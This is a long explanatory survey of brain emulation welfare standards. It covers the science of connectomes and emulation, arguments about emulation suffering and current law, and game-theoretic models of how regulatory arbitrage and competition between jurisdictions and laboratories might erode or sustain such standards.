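# Brain emulation welfare standards under regulatory arbitrage and competition

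## What brain emulation is and what welfare rules for it would regulate

A brain emulation is a computer model meant to match a particular brain's components and internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. To build one, researchers measure a real nervous system, map the connections between its cells and run the result as software. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the research programme in a 2008 roadmap. Supporters hope it will help them understand perception and memory, test treatments for brain disease faster, reduce experiments on live animals, and perhaps create a human-like form of AI.

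Nobody has emulated the brain of a mouse or a person, but models of worm and fly nervous systems now drive simulated bodies. If copying a brain's workings also copies its capacity for pain, somebody will have to decide what people may do to the copy. A welfare standard here means a binding or voluntary rule that limits what people may do to an emulation, for the emulation's own sake.

### Emulation, simulation and trained AI

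*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the fullest recent survey of the field, uses the 2008 roadmap's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any internal means. An emulation produces those outputs by running the same internal causal processes as the original.

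Their example is a large language model (software that learns to predict text) trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions quite well. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Most AI systems are even further from emulation, because their developers aren't trying to reproduce any particular brain. This matters for welfare because one can at least ask what a mouse would feel when assessing an emulated mouse, but a chatbot has no original whose feelings could serve as a guide.

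A model's behaviour is a poor guide to what kind of model it is. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) and three colleagues connected the wiring diagram of a roundworm to a mechanical model of a fly's body, then trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The combined model walked very much like a real fly, but the team calls the result biologically meaningless because the realism came from the training. An inspector who only watched such a model would learn almost nothing about whether it was an emulation, and would need to know how its developers had built it.

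The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) sets minimum requirements for calling a model a brain emulation. The model must include nearly all of the brain's neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses (the junctions between neurons), distinguish types of cell, represent each neuron at least as a single point that fires, and run at the timescale on which neurons fire. A model can meet these requirements and still be inaccurate. Each requirement is also a matter of degree, so anyone drafting a statute would have to set several thresholds.

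### From living tissue to running model

Work on an emulation starts with recording neurons in a living animal. Electrodes detect individual spikes, but from a few thousand cells at most. Fluorescent indicators cover far more cells but are usually too slow to resolve single spikes. Researchers may also use light to switch chosen neurons on or off and see what each one causes. Modellers later use the recordings to set the model's parameters and test its predictions.

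The next step is mapping, which requires a dead brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image them, mostly with electron microscopes. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes, which is still slow and expensive. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Expansion microscopy, a newer method, swells the tissue so that light microscopes can resolve synapses, and it preserves molecular labels that electron microscopy mostly misses.

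Finally, modellers turn the map into equations. They may represent a neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, or model the ion channels in its membrane in detail. They fit the unknown parameters to recordings where these exist, and otherwise infer what they can from structure. They then compare the model's activity with recordings they didn't use for fitting, or attach the model to a simulated body and see what it does.

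These stages differ greatly in what a regulator can act on. The recording and killing involve a live animal in a laboratory. The work after the scan uses only data, which a second team could copy and use to run the model without ever keeping an animal.

### Where the work stands

The table gives the position that Zanichelli and colleagues described in 2025.

| Organism | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Models |
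|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | About ten whole nervous systems | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged; tracing and correction under way | Some eye movements and responses to visual motion |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete brain, both sexes | Circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex | Partial cortical circuits |
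| Human | about 86 billion | About a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex | Simplified feasibility runs on supercomputers |

Even for the worm, researchers have recorded only about half of the neurons at single-cell resolution. Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing models on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all of them.

The newer work is mostly on flies. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, showed a model of 139,255 neurons and roughly fifty million synapses walking and grooming in a simulated body, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). The model cannot form memories because it has no plasticity, the ability of connections to change with experience. In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented a new map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing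 neuroscience*, which modellers can also use.

The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At $100 a neuron, a fly brain would cost some $14 million, a mouse brain $7 billion and a human brain more than $8 trillion. The mouse and human figures are probably too low at present prices because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace, though automation should bring prices down. A well-funded start-up can therefore afford to map the brain of an insect or a small fish, while mapping a mouse brain is for now a project on the scale of a national programme. Running the model is cheaper than making the map. A single graphics processor can handle an insect's nervous system, but a human-scale model would need one to three petabytes of memory and a very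 large computing cluster.

Brain emulation is limited by missing data as well as by money. In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) argue that wiring alone cannot supply the numbers a model needs, such as the strength of each synapse. Synapses that look alike can behave differently, and the brain's chemical state changes their effects from moment to moment. Learning to infer those numbers from images would require large datasets that pair molecular images with measured responses in the same tissue, and nobody has assembled them yet. Meanwhile, the cost of imaging is falling exponentially. For at least some years, there will probably be a growing number of brain maps that people can run as rough models, but few faithful models.

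The field is also tiny. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring areas. Interests overlap in a group that small. Philip Shiu, one of the survey's five authors, holds equity in Eon Systems, as the web edition discloses. Anyone proposing a standard would have few laboratories to persuade, but the field would lose a lot if even one or two of them moved to a more permissive country.

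### Why an emulation might suffer

Many philosophers hold that mental states depend on what a system's parts do, not on what the parts are made of. If they are right, a model that reproduced the causal organisation of a mouse's brain, including the processes that occur when the mouse is hurt, would be in pain when those processes ran. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) warns that developers could create enormous numbers of artificial systems that suffer, with no reliable way to detect their suffering.

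Sandberg (2014) proposed a principle of analogy for animal emulations in *Ethics of brain emulations*. As BioEdge quotes it, people should presume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system", and should treat it as they would the original. An experiment too painful to perform on a live mouse would then be too painful to perform on an emulated one. The principle applies even without proof that software can suffer. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg said he expected neither agreement nor easy proof on that question, and recommended caution for that reason.

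The main doubt is whether software can be conscious at all. The philosopher John Searle attributes consciousness to causal powers specific to biological brains, in which case even a perfect software model of a brain in pain would feel nothing. A narrower doubt is that consciousness may depend on processes below the level of the neuron, which current models leave out. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, suggests that physics may limit how far anyone can copy or predict a living brain, and that emulations without such limits could have a different moral status from people. On Aaronson's account, a workable moral code for emulations need not settle whether they are conscious.

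A precautionary rule may still be justified, but it could harm live animals. Sandberg (2015), in *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, presents the emulated animal as the ideal replacement for the live one. If regulators treat the two alike, they remove part of the reason for switching to emulations. If software turns out to feel nothing, the rule will have harmed live mice without sparing emulated ones any suffering.

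The analogy also weakens as the model departs from the original. It is weak for a fly model that cannot remember anything, and Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, says flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious. But poor fidelity is only partly reassuring. Gizmodo quoted an argument that the first conscious machines would be defective, would experience their own deficits, and would have no representative on any ethics committee. The principle of analogy looks like a sensible default for a faithful emulation of a mammal, but it gives little guidance either way for a poor one.

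### What a welfare standard could contain

No welfare standard for brain emulation has been enacted, so this section draws on laboratory animal rules and scattered proposals. *The Interests of Digital Minds* treats animal welfare guidelines as a source of inspiration but warns that digital minds may differ from animal minds in many ways. Some parts would carry over easily. A licence could specify who may run an emulation above a given size or fidelity, and for what purpose. A review committee could weigh the expected distress of a run against its scientific value, and refuse runs that mimic injury or prolonged fear if a milder run would answer the research question.

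Pain relief also carries over to emulations, and software might make it simpler. Sandberg suggests virtual painkillers, or leaving the pain systems out of the model. But a model without pain systems is useless for testing painkillers and might mispredict much else. So the researchers with the most distressing experiments would also have the strongest scientific reason to look for a jurisdiction that allowed those experiments.

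Copying, pausing and deleting are harder to regulate because animal rules offer no precedent. If one distressing run is a harm, ten thousand identical runs may be ten thousand harms, and then a cap on copies would matter more than any limit on a single run. Pausing an emulated mouse may be harmless, since nothing happens to it while it is paused. It is less clear whether deletion is harmful. Cision's *Can software suffer?*, a publisher's summary of Sandberg's 2014 paper, raises the question of what it means to "kill" one version while others keep running. A rule could require operators to keep a stored copy, which costs little for a fly and more for a mammal, but that would not reduce distress during the run.

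The content of a welfare standard depends largely on whether an emulation is human-like, meaning that it could state its wishes and make contracts, or animal-like, meaning that it could not. A human-like emulation could consent to a copy or object to a pause, so a standard for it would look more like labour law and medical consent than like animal husbandry. Sandberg notes that contract law would also need to change. An animal-like emulation needs someone else to speak for it. *Sims and Vulnerability* treats the vulnerability of emulated minds as more a matter of institutional design than of individual ethics. This seems right for animal-like emulations in particular, because they need a committee with the power to stop a run even when the operator is considerate.

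Enforcing any of these rules would require inspections. An inspector in an animal facility can count cages and examine the animals, but a mistreated emulation has no physical body to examine, and its operator can restore it to an earlier state in moments. Inspectors would have to rely on records of what ran, in how many copies and with what inputs, and would need some assurance that the operator had not edited the records.

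### The present law

No jurisdiction appears to protect emulations for their own sake. Animal research law generally covers only biological animals. The European Union's directive on animals used for scientific purposes covers live vertebrates and live cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives), and the United Kingdom's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act covers much the same animals. The main American statute is narrower in that it excludes rats and mice bred for research.

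These laws do not protect living fruit flies, so a regulator who applied the principle of analogy would place no limits on today's fly models. The zebrafish larva is the first organism in the table for which the principle would lead to any limits in Europe. The directive covers fish larvae once they can feed independently, at about five days after fertilisation, and the larvae in the survey are five to seven days old.

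American state legislatures have meanwhile moved in the opposite direction, with AI in mind and not emulation. Four states have enacted laws against AI personhood:

- Idaho's 2022 law reserves legal rights and personhood for human beings, as Fox News reported.
- North Dakota's ban became law in April 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023).
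- Utah's 2024 law forbids courts and government bodies to recognise personhood in AI, and in land, plants and bodies of water too.
- Tennessee's law, from April 2026, excludes AI, algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and machines of any type from the word "person" in the state's code, as the legislative tracker FastDemocracy records.

Tennessee's wording would clearly cover an emulated human brain, because an emulation is a software program. Idaho's wording is slightly less clear, because a lawyer could try to argue that an emulated human is a human being.

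Other bills had stalled or were still pending in mid-2026. Oklahoma's bill passed the state House 94 to 2 in March and then died in the Senate, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). In June, Tony Rost's essay *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) listed Ohio, Missouri, Washington and South Carolina among the states with pending bills. The Ohio and Missouri bills address personhood and would also declare AI systems non-sentient.

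That difference matters greatly for welfare rules, because a bar on personhood is compatible with a welfare standard, while a declaration of non-sentience removes the reason for having one. Animals are not legal persons either, and cruelty laws still protect them. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI as software, machines or systems capable of simulating "humanlike cognitive functions", including learning or problem solving. An emulated person would surely meet this definition and an emulated fly perhaps would not, so the bill could deny the sentience of the emulation with the strongest claim to it while leaving the fly's status open.

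Rost objects that none of these measures has an expiry date or a mechanism for scientific review, and fears they will have a chilling effect. He cites a 1996 act of Congress that stopped federal health officials from promoting gun control. The act did not ban research on gun violence, yet funding for that research fell by 96 percent. The parallel is loose, as Rost partly concedes, because the state bills do not affect research funding. The state measures can also be reversed, and the Nonhuman Rights Project is challenging Utah's law in court. Still, some states would probably already be committed to rejecting the premise of any future emulation standard in the United States.

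### Movement abroad, private work and override by states

Regulatory arbitrage is choosing a place, legal form or source of funds to avoid a rule that would otherwise apply. Leakage is the share of the activity stopped by a rule in one place that reappears where the rule does not apply. If a licensing rule stopped 100 distressing emulation runs at home and 30 of them took place abroad instead, leakage would be 30 percent, and the rule would still have prevented 70 runs.

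In a race to the bottom, jurisdictions or companies weaken their standards one after another because each fears losing ground to the others. This can happen without any leakage, since a minister who believes that laboratories are about to leave may relax a rule before any have moved.

It is unclear how competitive the field will become. In a 2013 study whose abstract appears in 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation*, Eth and colleagues named this as one of the two most uncertain factors in the technology's future, and judged moderately cooperative use the most likely outcome. "Competition" can also mean several things, and each requires different evidence.

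Whether people would move their work to another country to avoid a welfare rule depends on how hard it is to move. Someone running a finished fly model on a rented processor could do it with almost no effort or expense. A group mapping a mouse brain would have to relocate microscopes, trained staff and a supply of animals, so it might well accept a fairly burdensome rule rather than move.

Researchers can avoid some rules by moving from public to private work, without leaving the country. If a rule applies only to publicly funded research, a privately funded company can run the same experiment in the same city. A domestic law that covered everyone would close that gap, whatever other countries did.

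A state can override the standard without anyone evading it. A government that sees emulation as a strategic asset, meaning a technology it treats as important to its military or economic power, can exempt its own programmes, stop enforcing the standard or repeal it. None of this requires laboratories to relocate, so evidence that they rarely do would be of little use in judging the risk.

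## Models of competition between jurisdictions

No emulation welfare rule is in force, so claims about how laboratories and governments would respond to one rest on models. The simplest models cover a single laboratory's decision to stay in a jurisdiction or leave, and two governments' choice of standard. Researchers have also modelled races to build dangerous technology, and people who expect competition to erode precautions often rely on those models. The race models fit welfare less well than safety, because in them a racer who neglects precautions can also be harmed.

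### When a laboratory would move

A laboratory stays in a country with a welfare rule if C ≤ M + A, where C is the extra cost of working under that country's rule rather than the destination's, M is the cost of moving, and A is what the laboratory would lose by being elsewhere, such as grants or customers. All three should cover the same period, so C includes every year of compliance in that period.

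The figures in this example are invented and are in units of $100,000. A group that maps mouse brains and runs the resulting models faces C = 25, M = 20 and A = 15. Leaving would cost it M + A = 35 and save it C = 25, so it stays. A second group only runs finished models on rented processors. It has the same C and A, but its M is 1, so leaving would cost it 16 and save it 25, and it leaves.

A market-access rule admits a product, dataset or service only if its makers met a given standard wherever they worked. If losing the home market under such a rule would cost the second group another 12, A rises to 27 and the cost of leaving rises to 28, so the group stays. Some governments already apply such rules to other products.

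C also depends on neighbouring countries' standards. If the destination adopted a weak standard that cost the second group 10, C would fall to 15, and the group would not leave even if there were no market-access rule. A strict country therefore benefits when a neighbour adopts a standard, even one well below its own.

The condition is probably too coarse, because a laboratory doesn't have to move as a whole. It could keep its microscopes and staff at home and send only the most distressing runs abroad. For those runs M is close to zero, and A may be too if the funder never asks where they took place. A rule could therefore drive many runs abroad without causing any laboratory to relocate, and a count of relocated laboratories would miss them.

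### The standards game

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose a high or a low standard. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B sets a high standard | B sets a low standard |
|---|---|---|
| A sets a high standard | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A sets a low standard | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If jurisdiction B sets a high welfare standard, jurisdiction A gets a payoff of 4 by setting a low one, because work and investment move there, and 3 by setting a high one. If B sets a low standard, A gets 1 by setting a low one and 0 by setting a high one. A does better with a low standard in both cases, and so does B, so both set low standards and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both set high standards. This is a prisoner's dilemma and the simplest form of the race to the bottom.

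A trade penalty can make "both high" stable. Suppose a state that undercuts a high-standard partner loses 2 in trade. Undercutting then yields 2, less than the 3 each state gets under "both high", so neither gains by lowering its standard alone. Any penalty above 1 has this effect. But "both low" is also stable, because the penalty doesn't apply when neither state undercuts the other, and a state that raised its standard alone would drop from 1 to 0.

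The outcome then depends on what each state expects the other to do. With a penalty of 2, a state should go high if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. With a penalty of 3, a one-in-three chance is enough. States today would start from "both low", and a penalty for undercutting wouldn't move them, but rewarding the first mover might. If the penalty were a levy of 2 paid to the high-standard state, a state that went high alone would get 2, more than the 1 it gets by staying low.

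### Repetition and slow detection

States set standards repeatedly and can respond to what others did last time. Suppose two states each keep a high standard as long as the other does, and go low forever after a breach (a "grim trigger"). Let d be the discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. Keeping the agreement yields 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − d) in total. Breaking it yields 4 now and 1 in every later round, worth 4 + d/(1 − d). Keeping it is at least as good when d ≥ 1/3. This condition is easy to meet, because if a round is a year, a government would gain from breaking the agreement only if it discounted next year's payoff by more than two thirds.

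The minimum d rises quickly if cheating goes undetected. A state that cheats for k rounds before anyone notices gets 4 in each of those rounds and 1 in every round after, so the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ 1/3. For k = 5, d must be at least about 0.80. With d = 0.9, the bargain holds if cheating can stay hidden for ten rounds, but not for eleven.

The discount factor reflects both a government's patience and the chance that the agreement lasts. A government with a 50% chance each year of losing office to successors who would scrap the agreement has a d of at most 0.5. It would comply only if others could detect a breach within one round. Detection is likely to take longer for emulations because their operators could edit the records.

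Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result in a much richer model. Two firms each choose how fast to develop a technology while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Getting ahead of that research exposes both firms to a disaster that ends their profits. At intermediate levels of risk, the threat of a race can keep both firms at a safe pace only if hidden progress is discovered within a certain time. After that, the firm that cheated has a lead that retaliation cannot undo.

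But faster detection isn't always better. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same two economists, models firms that are each unsure whether their rival is rational or will race regardless. At middling levels of trust, speeding up detection can at first eliminate the outcome in which both stop early, because it makes waiting for proof that the rival has stopped more attractive. Even faster detection restores that outcome. Governments might likewise prefer to adopt an emulation standard only after a rival has.

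Another drawback of the grim trigger is that the wronged state punishes a breach by lowering its own standard, which harms the emulations in its own laboratories. A government that adopted the standard out of concern for emulations would hesitate to do that, so its rivals could doubt the threat. A trade penalty is more credible because it falls on the state that cheated.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

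The best-known model of a race that erodes precautions is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins much more than reducing safety does.

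Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it values it no more than a disaster. The paper solves for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its choice alone.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. The reduction also makes its own project riskier by ε, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), or 1 if that figure exceeds 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

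Safety falls as teams are added because each team is less likely to be the one whose carelessness counts. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
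| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information about capability increases the danger because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that can see a close rival will cut safety to stay ahead. The danger is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, but the other patterns have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and μ is large, adding teams reduces the danger because the winner of a large field is rarely a weak team. When μ and e are both low, public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge.

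Later work has mostly supported the result on the number of competitors. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that adding firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing for artificial general intelligence even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe caused by a rival would harm them anyway, so they may as well try to win.

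Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives illustrative figures for the value of a common rule. Three racing laboratories pass through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent. A single laboratory that restrains itself achieves much less, because its rivals only partly slow down. These figures depend heavily on the assumed level of danger and value of winning, so the direction of the effects deserves more weight than their size.

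The result about information has held up less well. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. In this model, public knowledge of the states' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. Otherwise, the benefit of discovering a wide gap, which leads both states to compete less, outweighs the danger of discovering a narrow one. This is mildly encouraging for proposals to open emulation laboratories' records. A well-designed inspection might also reveal how operators treat an emulation without revealing how good the emulation is.

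*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states racing to deploy a risky technology, each of which can deploy now or wait until it understands the technology better. A state that is only a little behind a bitter rival deploys early, while a state that is far behind, or less hostile, waits unless it catches up. If the same holds for emulation, the countries most tempted to relax a welfare rule would be those just behind a bitter rival.

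### Why the race models transfer only partly to welfare

In all these races, a careless racer risks losing its own prize. In the algebra above, only the loss of ε/n stops a team from cutting safety to zero. Skimping on an emulation's welfare is different because the harm falls on the emulation.

Suppose w measures the care a team takes over welfare, and care slows the team down as much as safety precautions do. Reducing w by ε still raises the team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth e more than losing. But it avoids the loss of ε/n that comes with reducing safety, because a mistreated emulation is just as useful to its owner as a well-treated one. Each team therefore gains by reducing w from any level, so every team reduces it to zero, whether there are two teams or five.

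Teams regain some restraint if neglect reduces the value of winning. Suppose total neglect reduces the winner's prize by a fraction v, and partial neglect reduces it proportionately less. The same kind of calculation then gives full care only if v is at least en/μ. With μ = 4, two bitter rivals (e = 1) would take full care only if total neglect reduced the prize by at least half. For five such rivals, the loss would have to exceed the whole prize, so no loss of this kind would be enough.

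A scandal or a market-access rule could impose such a cost, but only if someone finds out. *To regulate or not* (2019) includes this possibility in a repeated AI race, where careless teams work faster but earn nothing from their products in any round when others discover their carelessness. Suppose two teams compete for a market worth 12 a round, precautions cost 1, and careless teams work twice as fast. Against a careful rival, a team earns 5 by being careful and 8(1 − p) by being careless, where p is the chance of discovery. Being careful therefore earns more if p is above 3/8. A prize for finishing first would raise that threshold.

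The lack of a shared disaster also weakens the case that racers would agree to restrain themselves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, when the danger to the firms is low enough, each earns more if both race than if both hold back, so they have no reason to agree to hold back. Gan similarly finds that if delay brought no gain in safety knowledge, neither the racing laboratories nor a common rule designed to maximise their joint payoff would slow development.

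The standards game avoids this problem only by assuming that each government gets a payoff of 3 when both protect emulations and 1 when neither does. A government would have these payoffs if its voters or officials cared what happened to emulations. If they didn't, high standards in both jurisdictions might be worth only 0.5 to each government, since both would be paying for protections neither wanted. Both would then prefer low standards, and there would be no dilemma for a treaty to solve. This seems to be the main weakness of arguments that move straight from AI safety races to emulation welfare.

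There is some evidence that real people weigh their own risk less than these models suggest. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a game between paired participants in which unsafe development was faster and paid more, but raised the player's own chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players facing the 60 and 90 percent maximums made unsafe choices about equally often. In later analyses of 338 participants, the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one, and players who were behind also tended to take more risks.

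If laboratories behave like that, removing the risk to the racer might change less than the algebra implies, and a rival's visible restraint might matter more. But the researchers hadn't planned those analyses in advance, and no group in the experiment faced zero risk, which is the case closest to welfare.

### The case that competition improves rules

An older theory reaches the opposite conclusion. *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout, 1956) addresses a standard problem in public finance, which is that people understate how much they want a public service in the hope that others will pay for it. Tiebout argued that people reveal what they want by moving. A family leaving the city picks a suburb with good schools, and somebody else picks one with a municipal golf course. The more communities there are, and the more they differ, the closer each household gets to what it wants.

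Tiebout's argument depends on seven assumptions. Households move freely, know what every community offers, have many communities to choose from and don't depend on a local job. No community's services help or harm another's residents. Each community has a size at which its services cost least per head, and it recruits or sheds residents to reach that size. Tiebout admitted that moving is costly in reality, and that the higher the cost, the worse the match between people and services.

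On this view, standards need not all fall to the lowest level. Investors and scientists who dislike cruelty, or just want clear rules, could gather in strict jurisdictions while others gathered in lax ones. C could even be negative for a laboratory whose donors insisted on a licence. A government with a needlessly clumsy rule would lose laboratories to one that protected emulations equally well at lower cost, which would be an improvement.

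Bewley (1981), in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, showed that a rigorous version of Tiebout's result holds only under special assumptions that make local public goods essentially private. When Bewley relaxed these assumptions, sometimes there was no equilibrium, and sometimes there was one that could be improved for some people without hurting anyone else. The theory has still been influential. Tax Justice Network, a campaign group critical of tax competition, calls Tiebout's paper arguably the central intellectual foundation of the case for such competition.

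In Tiebout's model, households move to get services for themselves. An animal-like emulation cannot move or vote, and the welfare rule restrains its operator, who can move. Cheap relocation, which helps households in Tiebout's model, therefore hurts emulations in the relocation condition.

Tiebout also recognised that the argument weakens when one community's conduct affects another's residents, and wrote that in serious cases "some form of integration may be indicated". If people in a strict country are distressed by what happens to emulations in a lax one, Tiebout's remedy for such distress would be a shared rule. If nobody minds, the lax country's policy would be a success under the model, because the model considers only residents' preferences.

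Human-like emulations would fit the theory better if the law let them choose where to run. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, the philosopher Bartek Chomanski favours competing institutions over a single central one for protecting emulated minds. But freedom to leave would itself be a demanding welfare standard, and somebody would have to enforce it against the operator who holds their files.

### Quantities that would decide between the models

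Both theories allow laboratories to move after a rule changes, so movement alone cannot distinguish between them. If C is a few percent of a project's budget and M + A is several times larger, few laboratories will leave and neither theory will have much to explain. The useful measurement is the share of runs, as well as of laboratories, for which C exceeds M + A.

The two models are easier to tell apart by how other governments respond when one jurisdiction lowers its welfare standards. In a race to the bottom, competitors would lower theirs within a few years. Under Tiebout's sorting, the gap between strict and lax jurisdictions persists, and some laboratories, staff or donors move to the strict ones. A study would therefore need dated records of rules in many jurisdictions as well as counts of activity. It would also have to separate imitation from shared causes, since two countries may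 relax their rules in the same year because of the same scientific advance.

The payoffs also need measuring. Surveys and referendums could show how much cost voters would accept to protect emulations, including those abroad, and so whether "both high" is worth more to a government than "both low". For companies, the gain from ignoring welfare is faster or cheaper work, which has to be weighed against the loss if the neglect is exposed, multiplied by the chance of exposure. If neglect saves a month on a five-year project and discovery would close the operator's largest market, even a fairly small chance of discovery might deter it.

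## Predictions that competition would erode or protect the welfare of emulations

Predictions about how competition would affect emulations began long before anyone could run an emulated fly, and most concern human-like emulations that do paid work. Pessimists expect countries with strict welfare rules to fall behind and drop them. Optimists expect emulations to spend their earnings on protection or move somewhere that treats them well. Both predictions depend on emulations being valuable workers, which cheap trained AI has made much less likely.

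### Shulman's argument from growth

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines emulations that can replace people in almost any job. The argument about rules has four steps:

1. Operators who can copy and delete emulations freely get more work out of the same hardware.
2. A country that forbids this grows more slowly.
3. Its rivals then drop their own rules, or the fastest-growing country overtakes them.
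4. Rules therefore survive only under a "singleton", a form of global governance strong enough to control the competition.

An operator could save an emulation's state when it is rested and alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, then delete the copy and reuse the hardware. Shulman suggests this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than about an hour. Operators could also teach millions of copies in different ways and build the next generation from the best performers. Some operators would alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery, and Shulman expects most such changes to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill. Emulations that resisted deletion would be less profitable, so the market would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

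Shulman adopts economist Robin Hanson's idea that an emulation economy might double every few weeks. Suppose two economies start at the same size. One allows free copying and deletion and doubles every 4 weeks, while the other forbids them and doubles every 5. After 52 weeks, the first has doubled 13 times and the second 10.4 times, so the first is about 6 times larger (2^2.6). After two years, it is about 37 times larger. If the faster economy instead doubled every 15 years, roughly today's pace, the same proportional difference in doubling times would take 195 years to produce a sixfold gap.

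A modest loss of productivity can have this effect because emulated workers come from factories. If both countries reinvest the same share of output in hardware and new copies, growth is proportional to output per machine, so a rule that cuts output per machine by a fifth lengthens the doubling time from 4 weeks to 5. A rule that cut it by 2 percent would leave the unregulated country only about 20 percent larger after a year. Shulman's argument therefore applies much more strongly to rules that greatly reduce output. Banning copying and deletion would do so. Banning distress might reduce output only slightly, because a copy can do an hour's work without being miserable, though the ban would stop many of the experiments with altered software.

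Shulman suggests that a country with a large enough lead could disarm the others or spread its values by force. A country that stays strict alone could therefore lose the power to set any standard, whereas in the standards game it only gets a poor payoff.

The growth estimate is weak, though. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson notes that farming and then industry each sped up growth between 60 and 250 times, and infers that the economy could next double every week to a month. But dividing the current doubling time of 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing Hanson's later book for Econlib (2016), called the arguments for monthly doubling "astoundingly weak". Zoning and scarce natural resources would slow growth, as would any essential job that emulations did badly and people had to do at their usual speed.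 If the economy doubled every three months, a rule that cut output by a fifth would leave an unregulated country 1.7 times the size of a regulated one after a year, which would give strict countries much longer to negotiate.

### Hanson's emulation economy

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) gives the example of an emulated contract lawyer deciding whether to let someone copy her. She agrees as long as each new copy could earn enough for a life worth living. Even a few such lawyers would push the wage for contract law down to the lowest that any of them would accept. Hanson's growth model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* gives a similar result for the whole economy, with consumption per mind eventually falling as fast as computer prices.

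In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson broke an emulation's wage down into the cost of the hardware, a share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get two good workers to compete for the job. The training share would be tiny. A $10 million training bill spread over a million copies that each worked 1,000 hours would add one cent an hour.

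Low wages would also determine who gets copied. Hanson expects lenders to finance the capable people with the most pliable values, because they are the most likely to repay. Emulations that accept a short life would have an advantage too. A copy that works for eight hours and then ends needs a third as much hardware per hour of work as one that also rests for sixteen hours. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson therefore predicts that most emulations would be temporary copies, deleted after a short task.

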